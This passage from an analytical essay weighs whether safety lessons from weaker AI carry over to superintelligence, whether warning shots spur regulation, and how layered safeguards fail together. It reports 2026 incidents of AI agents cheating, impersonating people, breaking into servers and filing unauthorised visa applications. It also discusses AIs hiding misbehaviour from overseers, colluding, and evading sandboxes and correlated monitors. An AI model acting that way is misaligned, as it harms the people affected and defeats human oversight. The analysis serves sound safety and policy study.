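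Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, but he is much less hopeful. He would give a single critical try about a two-thirds chance of success if optimism were the only other difficulty. With those odds, the chance that at least one of two independent tries fails is 56%. He thinks poor understanding of AI and secrecy between companies make the odds worse, and competition makes them worse still. He estimates an 80% or 90% chance that current plans fail.

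### How much has to carry over

Both sides expect some lessons from weak AIs to carry over to strong ones. As several commenters on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* noted, they disagree about how many, and the essay's historical examples can't settle that. The examples show that a well-prepared project can still fail, but they don't show how closely a weak AI resembles a superintelligence.

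Yudkowsky gave rough numbers in an exchange with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He imagines two dozen things changing between AIs whose failures people can observe and AIs whose failures kill the observers. Twelve show early signs, and researchers anticipate another six by looking for them. The remaining six take everyone by surprise, and a third of the solutions that had worked in tests then fail. Yudkowsky thinks that would be enough to kill everyone.

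His conclusion depends heavily on how many solutions must work and how reliable each one is. Let t be the chance that a solution found with weak AIs still works with a strong one. If developers have one solution for each of the eighteen problems they found, and need all of them to work, the chance of success is t¹⁸. If they have two independent solutions for each problem and need only one of the two to work, the chance is (1 − (1 − t)²)¹⁸.

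| Chance that each solution carries over (t) | 5 problems, one solution each | 18 problems, one solution each | 18 problems, two independent solutions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 13% | 0.07% | 12% |
| 90% | 59% | 15% | 83% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 99.8% |

If each problem has two independent solutions, someone who thinks t is 90% can be fairly hopeful, but someone who thinks it is 67% should not be. Nobody has measured t, and it surely differs from one problem to another.

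Shlegeris questions whether so much would change at once, because machine learning does not normally produce many sudden jumps together. He also argues that pessimists need to explain why a particular difference between tests and real use would make a safeguard fail, because a difference is not alarming in itself. The difference that worries him most is that AIs might be working against their overseers, since researchers would then see only the problems that the AIs could not hide. If developers could be confident that this was not happening, he would worry much less about the moment when AIs became able to take over. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly thinks a lot depends on how often failed alignment produces an AI that wants power rather than one that merely cheats or behaves erratically.

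Researchers could learn something about t by developing a fix on one model and applying it, unchanged, to several stronger generations. If the fix kept working, Christiano and Marks would have more reason for hope. If every generation needed a new fix, or the old problem returned in a form the fix did not cover, Yudkowsky's numbers would look more realistic. The results would be reliable only if the stronger models could not recognise the tests, and AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether the newer Claude models can.

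It also matters whether misbehaviour appears before AIs are good at hiding it. Marks suggested in 2022 that deception might appear early enough to give people some chances to practise dealing with it, and the incidents of 2026 support this so far. Agents cheated, impersonated people and broke into servers, and people eventually caught them. These incidents are weaker evidence that agents did nothing subtler, which people would have been less likely to catch.

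Better methods for reading a model's internal activity could help with both questions. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in them, because a critical failure becomes an ordinary one if people discover an AI's dangerous plan before it can act. Another commenter replied that the company would carry on even after such a discovery, for fear that a rival would catch up.

Failed fixes in weaker models would be more informative than successful ones. If fixes that worked on one model regularly failed on the next, it would be hard to believe that they would work on a superintelligence, but even if they regularly kept working, the last step could still be different. One commenter illustrates this with the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, arguing that exploding bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful is no help unless the small explosions reveal something about what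 the large one would do.

Even excellent physics did not prevent a serious miscalculation of a real bomb's yield. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but the designers were able to correct their calculations afterward.

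### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think people will have decades to learn. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will probably change society about as slowly as electricity did. People first have to turn a new model into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

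Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes can do serious harm, often with good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help doctors notice cases they don't already suspect.

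Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI has to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because its owner had told it to fetch them quickly, the owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and say the rate of adoption is a key measure to watch.

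By that measure, 2026 looked fairly normal in everyday life. In September, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026) that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life". In November, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Both were describing ordinary users, whose behavior is weak evidence of how AI developers use their own most capable models.

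Some of the most worrying failures of 2026 did not depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications although the State Department had not chosen to use it. An organisation can decide what work to give an AI, but it can't rely on that decision to keep out somebody else's agent. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to put the main defences outside the model, for example by improving cybersecurity. That would help whether or not they are right about the pace of change.

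Slow adopters also learn mostly about old models. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, a hospital that spends two years testing an agent will finish when the best agents can do tasks 64 times as long as when the test began. The hospital will have learned a good deal about the agent it tested, but whether this helps with the newest ones depends, once again, on how much carries over.

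Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is most doubtful if developers can make AI much more capable without waiting for the rest of society. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their assumptions, asks what would follow if developers could not build human-level AI in isolation from the outside world. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years partly because companies needed experience on real roads and had to keep each stage safe enough to continue. AI research depends less on the outside world, since many of its experiments run on the company's own computers. If AIs took over most of that research, they could become far more capable while hospitals were still testing earlier versions.

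Narayanan (2026) now says, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for more evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect hospitals and banks to learn from their mistakes with AI, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a developer whose AIs are improving themselves, because the danger would begin before anyone else had adopted those AIs.

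### From a burning house to a burning city

Fire is a useful test of how far lessons from small failures apply to large ones, because the physics is the same in a burning house and a burning city. Cities still burned down long after firefighters had learned to deal with single houses. In a large fire, heat can ignite buildings across a street before any flame touches them, and wind can carry burning embers over the firefighters' heads. The city may also run out of engines. If it has twenty and each burning building needs four, it can fight five such fires at once, so its excellent record with one or two is little evidence of how it will cope with six.

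A simple model shows how sudden the change can be. Let R be the average number of other buildings that each burning building ignites. If R is below 1, a fire that starts in one building will destroy an average of

1 / (1 − R)

buildings, including the first. That is two buildings if R is 0.5, five if it is 0.8 and twenty if it is 0.95. If R is above 1, the fire may keep growing until it runs out of buildings or reaches a barrier. A dry wind could raise R from 0.8 to 1.1 without changing anything about how wood burns. A fire chief who had seen hundreds of fires on calm days would have good evidence that they usually stopped after a few buildings, and would be badly wrong about the windy day.

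This supports Yudkowsky's claim that methods can work many times and then fail when conditions change, and it shows that the failure needs no mysterious cause. Christiano could reply that the chief should have measured R and could have watched it approach 1 without letting the city burn. To do the same, AI researchers would need an equivalent of R for deception or loss of control, which they do not yet have.

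Before the fire of 1906, insurers' engineers warned San Francisco about its water supply. The fire department's past successes did not carry over to a fire of that size, but the engineers' understanding of pipes, valves and wooden buildings did. An AI developer who knows only that retraining usually stops a model from deceiving people is in much the same position as the fire department. A developer who understood why the model deceived people would be closer to the position of the engineers, though the engineers had also been able to study other cities that had burned.

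## Whether a warning shot leads governments to act

San Francisco's insurers knew what was wrong with the city's water mains, but only the city could replace them. People who understand a danger from AI may likewise be unable to make developers or governments respond to it. Some hope that a warning shot will prompt action where their arguments have not. This has sometimes happened after older disasters, and the incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether it will happen with AI.

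### Past disasters and international agreements

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet officials said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards.

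The Three Mile Island accident, seven years before Chernobyl, led to no treaty. American regulators changed operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own rules. But very little radiation escaped and none of it harmed a neighbouring country, so governments saw the accident as an American problem.

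A comparison of these two accidents with the discovery of the ozone hole and with several epidemics suggests that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions:

- An international body with technical expertise already exists.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests point the same way.
- A workable response is ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Without the agency, governments might have spent years agreeing on a forum for talks.

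The ozone hole also met these conditions, but only after a long wait. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but the chemical industry successfully resisted regulation for about ten years. By the time researchers discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations had laid the groundwork for a treaty and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. The measurement alarmed governments enough to act, even without any sudden loss of life. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out 98% of the chemicals it covers.

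COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to only limited international cooperation. Scientists disputed its cause, and governments competed for vaccines. Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct enforcement power and does not include the United States.

These cases are a rough guide at best. They were chosen because they are well documented and often mentioned in debates about AI, so they are not a representative sample. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and a handful of cases can't show which conditions are necessary. Knowing that governments signed a treaty also makes it easier to conclude that their interests were aligned. The cases do show that severity alone is not enough to produce a binding agreement. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency was available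 to help, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

A treaty may also do little to prevent the next accident. The two Chernobyl conventions dealt with warning and assistance and did not make any reactor safer.

AI meets few of the five conditions. It has no equivalent of the atomic agency, and the leading countries are rivals. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying of cooperation with China, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading". Britain has called for an international agreement on human control of AI, but so far this is only a proposal.

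### Eight conditions for an AI warning shot

A 2026 framework lists eight conditions that an AI warning shot would have to meet to produce an effective response. Its authors want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, so they set a high bar for what counts as effective. The table applies these conditions to a cyberattack on infrastructure in which the attackers rely heavily on AI.

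| Condition | What it means | An AI-aided attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Plausible, since hackers have attacked power grids without AI and agents can now do much of the work |
| Timely | It happens early enough for people to prevent something worse | Probably, since existing models can already help attackers |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts everyday life |
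| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Doubtful, because experts have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it | Fairly likely, though attackers may hide their methods |
| Backlash | People want to restrain AI development | Doubtful, because they may want more AI for defence |
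| Response available | A workable policy has advocates ready to promote it | Depends on earlier preparation, not on the attack |

Several of these judgements could easily go the other way. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They damaged no equipment, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. A 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine was technically more impressive but attracted little attention outside the security profession. The framework treats the American attack as far more visceral. Ukrainians who lost power might have disagreed, so anyone using this condition has to decide whose reaction matters.

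Whether investigators can attribute an incident to AI is also hard to predict. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not immediately clear whether the attackers had used AI. Investigators sometimes get a clue from the speed of an attack, or the developer may notice that somebody is misusing its model. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers would leave less evidence.

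The conclusion also depends on whether a warning shot has to meet all eight conditions. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 17% of the time, or 43% of the time if each chance were 90%. But the conditions are not independent, since a sudden attack is also more likely to be visceral. Governments may also act when several conditions are missing. The ozone hole was invisible to the naked eye and arguably not very visceral, yet it led to the Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful environmental treaties.

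The framework concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should not wait for one. The advice is sound even if the conclusion is too pessimistic, because the condition people can most easily influence is whether a good policy is ready.

### Whether people have to be prepared, and whether they need a disaster

Elmore goes further in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, arguing that people will see a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what such a disaster would mean. She imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether hospitals should have kept the patients alive.

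Elmore's own example of a successful warning shot is ChatGPT. She knew enough about language and computing to be alarmed when a machine could hold a conversation, and within months she left her job in another field and founded the campaign group PauseAI US. The reaction of one unusually well-prepared person is weak evidence of how legislatures would react.

The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on her essay, argues that a warning shot by definition causes no catastrophe, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney threatened users, and many people found this funny because it could not carry out the threats. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has therefore promised very little unless they say in advance what would count as one.

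Other people think that governments can become concerned without a disaster. Politicians could usually wait for a factory fire before acting because the fire was unlikely to harm them. An AI catastrophe might kill them, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it if they believe it is possible. Supporters of this view also point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted disarmament.

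The nuclear example is not very comforting. The United States and the Soviet Union understood the danger of nuclear weapons well, but they also saw the advantage of having them. They could not agree on the details of disarmament, and both built enormous arsenals.

The events of early 2026 support the claim that a government can change course without first suffering a disaster. The Trump administration took office intending to free AI from government constraints. By May it was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The main reason was a new class of models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, that could find security flaws extraordinarily fast.

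Concern about what AI could do led to a mild, non-binding policy. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

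### What governments did after the summer's incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. In early August, the White House showed AI companies its framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). But officials said they were considering whether to extend the reviews to open models, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

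Political pressure grew in September. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A large coalition asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor.

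Trump instead signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to consider the auditors' reports. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

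The White House launched its Super Intelligence Force in early October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to visa applications that an Anthropic model had filed by mistake. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it discussed no new laws or rules.

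On 3 December the task force and the companies set their first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) confirms that the accord is still non-binding.

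Voluntary schemes can work. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up a body that carried out rigorous inspections, and its methods later spread to other countries. But it worked alongside a federal regulator with legal powers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the small federal centre that assesses new AI models had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

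California's proposals went further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November, include independent testing throughout a model's development and state powers to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

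By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but some would require more than others.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 | First appeared |
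|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on advanced AI | Encourages 30 days of government access before release | Signed; access is voluntary | Before the breach |
| White House accord | Commits companies to controls, outside audits and board committees | Signed; non-binding | After |
| California's executive order | Tells state agencies to develop safety plans | Signed; directed at agencies | After |
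| California's recommendations | Would require independent testing and allow emergency shutdowns | Proposal | After |
| FRONTIER Act | Would set up independent evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill | Draft before, revision after |
| MONITOR Act | Would require approval before an advanced model's release | Bill | After |
| SAFE AI Act | Would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on capability growth | Discussion draft | After |

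None of the signed measures in the table legally requires an AI company to do anything. Many fires also led to little or no binding law in the first few months. New York took more than a year to pass its main laws after the Triangle fire, so it is too early to conclude that the incidents of 2026 failed to produce regulation.

### What the incidents caused

The Hugging Face breach cannot have caused the plan behind the FRONTIER Act, because the plan already existed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft framework in early June. Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin proposed the Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This was one week after Hugging Face disclosed the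 attack and two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

It may have affected how the plan changed. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, while none of the three proposals in December would override stronger state laws. This is a large change, but in those six months OpenAI also released a model that reached its highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, whistleblowers came forward, and the country held congressional elections. Any of these could have made politicians more willing to regulate AI.

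California offers better evidence that the incidents led a government to act, because the same governor decided differently on similar ideas. Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher AI safety bill two years earlier, then revived parts of it amid alarm about the incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Models had also become much more capable in the meantime, so the incidents were probably not the only reason, but they seem to have mattered.

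The visa applications are an even clearer case, because the task force acted directly in response to them. The harm was trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but the victim may have mattered more than the damage, since a model had filed false paperwork with the federal government.

These events fit Elmore's argument fairly well, because politicians reacted fastest where a draft or vetoed bill already existed. The incidents also fit the view that concern can grow without a catastrophe, since nobody died in any of them. They give much less support to the hope that a warning shot will quickly produce strong rules.

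### Learning the wrong lesson

A common mistake governments make when responding to a warning shot is to regulate only the last failure, as British governments did when they passed fire laws for one type of building at a time. After 2026, an obvious rule would be to keep AI agents off the internet during dangerous tests. This would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not stop an agent from sabotaging its own developer's research or criminals from misusing a model after its release.

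The proposals of late 2026 mostly avoid this mistake. California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act both address recursive self-improvement, although no known accident has resulted from it. Their supporters are using the attention that smaller failures attracted to address a larger danger, as people who hope for warning shots want.

Timing may be the bigger problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. AI agents will probably be far more capable by then. The government would almost immediately have emergency powers to halt a dangerous model, but officials would need to recognise the danger without most of the testing system the act is meant to create.

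Congress could also pass a weak law and consider the matter settled. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger rules later. The history of steamboats partly supports this worry. Congress did replace its vague 1838 law with a better one, but only after fourteen years and many more deaths.

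A warning shot can also cause an overreaction. After Three Mile Island, American companies cancelled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012. The accident caused no immediate deaths, and if coal plants supplied some of the electricity those reactors would have produced, their air pollution probably killed far more people than the accident did. A rule that kept useful medical AI out of hospitals because an unrelated AI agent had attacked a website could do similar harm.

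A warning shot may persuade governments and companies to build more powerful AI. After attackers misused one of its models in 2025, Anthropic argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defending against such attacks. Defenders need good tools, but this argument gives developers a reason to build a more capable model after every attack that the previous model made possible.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also backed the rapid construction of data centres and promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The new audits may make that expansion safer if they are rigorous. Otherwise, the accord could mainly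 reassure the public while companies build the next generation of models.

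## Several safeguards at once, and why they can fail together

In late 2026, governments and companies were considering outside audits, independent tests and emergency powers to shut down a model, among other measures. Any one of them would miss some dangers, but that alone is no reason to reject it, since no single measure made people safe from fire either. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for several safeguards in succession, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This can make a system far safer than any single safeguard could, provided that the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

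### Crawford's argument

In his essay for The Roots of Progress, Crawford sorts the improvements in fire safety into five groups. Firefighting improved as steam and diesel pumps replaced hand pumps, hydrants supplied more water, and disciplined departments replaced volunteers who sometimes fought each other at the scene. Alarms got faster, first with the telegraph and telephone and later with smoke detectors and sprinklers, which don't need anyone to notice the fire. Electric light and heating replaced open flames. Builders turned from wood to brick, stone and concrete. Better exits and less flammable furnishings saved people in buildings that still caught fire.

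Crawford thinks that relying on prevention alone is like lining up dominoes and trying to stop anyone from tipping the first one. Removing the fuel is more robust, because a spark then matters less. He sees the same pattern in road safety, where seat belts, traffic lights, driving lessons and campaigns against drunk driving all helped. He expects AI safety to come gradually from many layers too, and wants people to "embrace every idea that can provide any increment of security".

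Crawford is replying to people who dismiss any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. He grants that half-measures can create false confidence, that weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster reveals them, and that some disasters may be too catastrophic to learn from. But he argues that all-or-nothing thinking is counterproductive and that history supports accumulating partial measures.

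This does not really answer the objection, because nobody could add a missing layer after an irretrievable failure. A weaker version of his conclusion is easier to defend: a cheap safeguard that lowers the chance of catastrophe is worth having even if it would not be enough alone. The exception is a safeguard that encourages people to take more risks. If a filter halves the danger of each release, but the developer feels reassured and makes three times as many releases, the total danger rises by half.

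Some of the measures in the essay also depend on each other. A reader of The Roots of Progress noted that hydrants work only if the nozzles suit the water pressure, and that this matters only if the firefighters arrive quickly. This interdependence seems to make the system more fragile, although the reader thought it created resilience. If an alarm, an engine and a hydrant each work 90% of the time and fail independently, firefighters who need all three will succeed only 73% of the time. If any one of three such safeguards were enough, the building would be safe 99.9% of the time.

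### Layers that work whatever the cause

Some fire precautions deal with one known cause. A wiring standard, for example, does nothing to prevent a fire started by a dropped cigarette. Other precautions limit the harm however the fire began. A fire wall holds back flames, a sprinkler responds to heat, and an exit lets people escape.

In February 1991 a contractor left a pile of rags soaked in linseed oil in an empty office on the 22nd floor of a 38-storey tower in Philadelphia, and the rags started a fire. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Highrise Office Building Fire One Meridian Plaza Philadelphia, Pennsylvania* (1991) describes what followed. More than 300 firefighters came, and three of them died. After eleven hours the commander withdrew everyone because the building might collapse. The fire consumed eight floors before it reached the 30th, which had sprinklers. Ten sprinkler heads stopped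 it there, and whoever installed them did not need to predict what would start a fire.

Other safeguards in the tower failed, some of them together. The main and backup power lines ran through the same unprotected enclosure, so the fire cut both. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The emergency generator also failed. Walls that should have resisted fire had unsealed openings around pipes and ducts, which let smoke into the stairs.

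People are often the common cause when several safeguards fail together. In American fires between 2017 and 2021 that were large enough to set off sprinklers, the sprinklers operated 92% of the time and were effective in 97% of those cases, or 89% overall, according to Bieber's *NFPA sprinkler statistics*. Of the systems that did not operate, 61% had been switched off and only 9% failed because of damaged parts. Someone who switches off the sprinklers for building work may also be blocking the exits and bringing in flammable material.

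Several safeguards failed together at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong estate where a fire killed 168 people in November 2025. Contractors renovating the estate used materials without fire retardant, blocked escape routes and disabled fire systems, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong wraps up probe into ‘preventable’ deadly fire* (2026). Workers had also made openings from the scaffolding into the stairwells. *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026) recounts that smoke entered both stairwells of the first tower almost immediately, so the second staircase was little help.

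The estate's safeguards also shared an assumption about where a fire would start. *Wang Fuk Court fire result of 'systemic failure' in policy* (Wong, 2026) reports that experts told the inquiry Hong Kong's building rules focused largely on fires that start indoors, but this one started outside. Even a safeguard that works without anyone knowing what will cause a fire can depend on where the fire starts.

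### What the AI equivalents are

Many AI safeguards resemble the wiring standard in that developers have to anticipate the problem. This is true of training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering out known attacks and testing for a listed dangerous ability. The safeguards in the table depend much less on anticipating the problem, though the comparison with buildings is loose.

| In a building | AI equivalent | Why it can work without knowing the cause | How it can still fail |
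|---|---|---|---|
| Fire wall | Sandboxes and limits on what an agent may access | It limits the harm from an attack, a mistake or a misunderstanding | The agent finds a way around it |
| Sprinkler | An automatic halt when an agent exceeds its permissions | It responds to the action, whatever the motive | The agent does harm with the permissions it has |
| Exit | Backups, and staff who can do the work without the AI | People can stop using the system first and investigate later | People come to depend on the AI and let the alternative decay |

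Monitoring can belong to either group. A monitor that looks for known kinds of deception depends on prior knowledge of them. AISI caught its agent by watching for any unusual flow of data, which doesn't require that knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which favours safeguards that work without such prior knowledge.

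Such safeguards help only if they are turned on. OpenAI had left several off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, much as the renovation in Hong Kong removed several layers of protection at once.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Take three safeguards that each fail to stop one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

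Now let a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a fault in a log that they all rely on. The shared cause occurs 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and each safeguard fails for its own reasons another 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1 in 93.

The system is now almost eleven times as likely to fail, although no safeguard has become less reliable. Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, and this fraction soon matters more than the number of safeguards.

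| Share of failures with a common cause | Three layers all fail | Ten layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 508 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

If each safeguard fails one time in ten, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause that disables every safeguard at once (a beta factor of 10%), going from three safeguards to ten lowers the chance that all of them fail together only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 100. Developers would do better to keep three safeguards and halve the beta factor, which would lower the chance to 1 in 171.

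Safeguards can also fail together without any shared fault, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to catch and half are hard, and each safeguard misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each safeguard still misses 10% on average, but all three will miss about 1 attack in 292, even if their misses are independent within each half.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) concludes that people should measure independence for each pair of safeguards instead of inferring it from who made them. Two companies may have different owners and staff but train their models on much the same public data.

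### How often AI safeguards fail together

Developers increasingly use one AI to check another, so it matters whether AIs make the same mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared several ways of screening the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their mistakes had been independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%. A list of fixed rules missed more than either judge, 13.4%. Yet the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

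Someone choosing a second safeguard by its accuracy would have picked the other judge and let through four times as many dangerous actions. But fixed rules are not always a good choice. On a set of actions from areas the rules were not written for, they missed more than half.

Safeguards that rely on AI may become more likely to fail together as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using models from different developers helps somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more strongly correlated errors. But models from different developers can still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a usual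 range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Safeguards that tend to fail together can still be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Even so, taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Results were less encouraging in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), where such voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% if one model had written every version.

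### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

These experiments concern mistakes, and a developer also needs to know whether methods for giving an AI acceptable aims would fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques. For each one, they ask whether it might fail under any of seven conditions:

- **Cost:** the technique is expensive or makes the AI less useful, so developers may not adopt it.
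- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- **Collusion:** AIs work together to undermine the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
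- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it should work | Conditions it seems to withstand |
|---|---|---|
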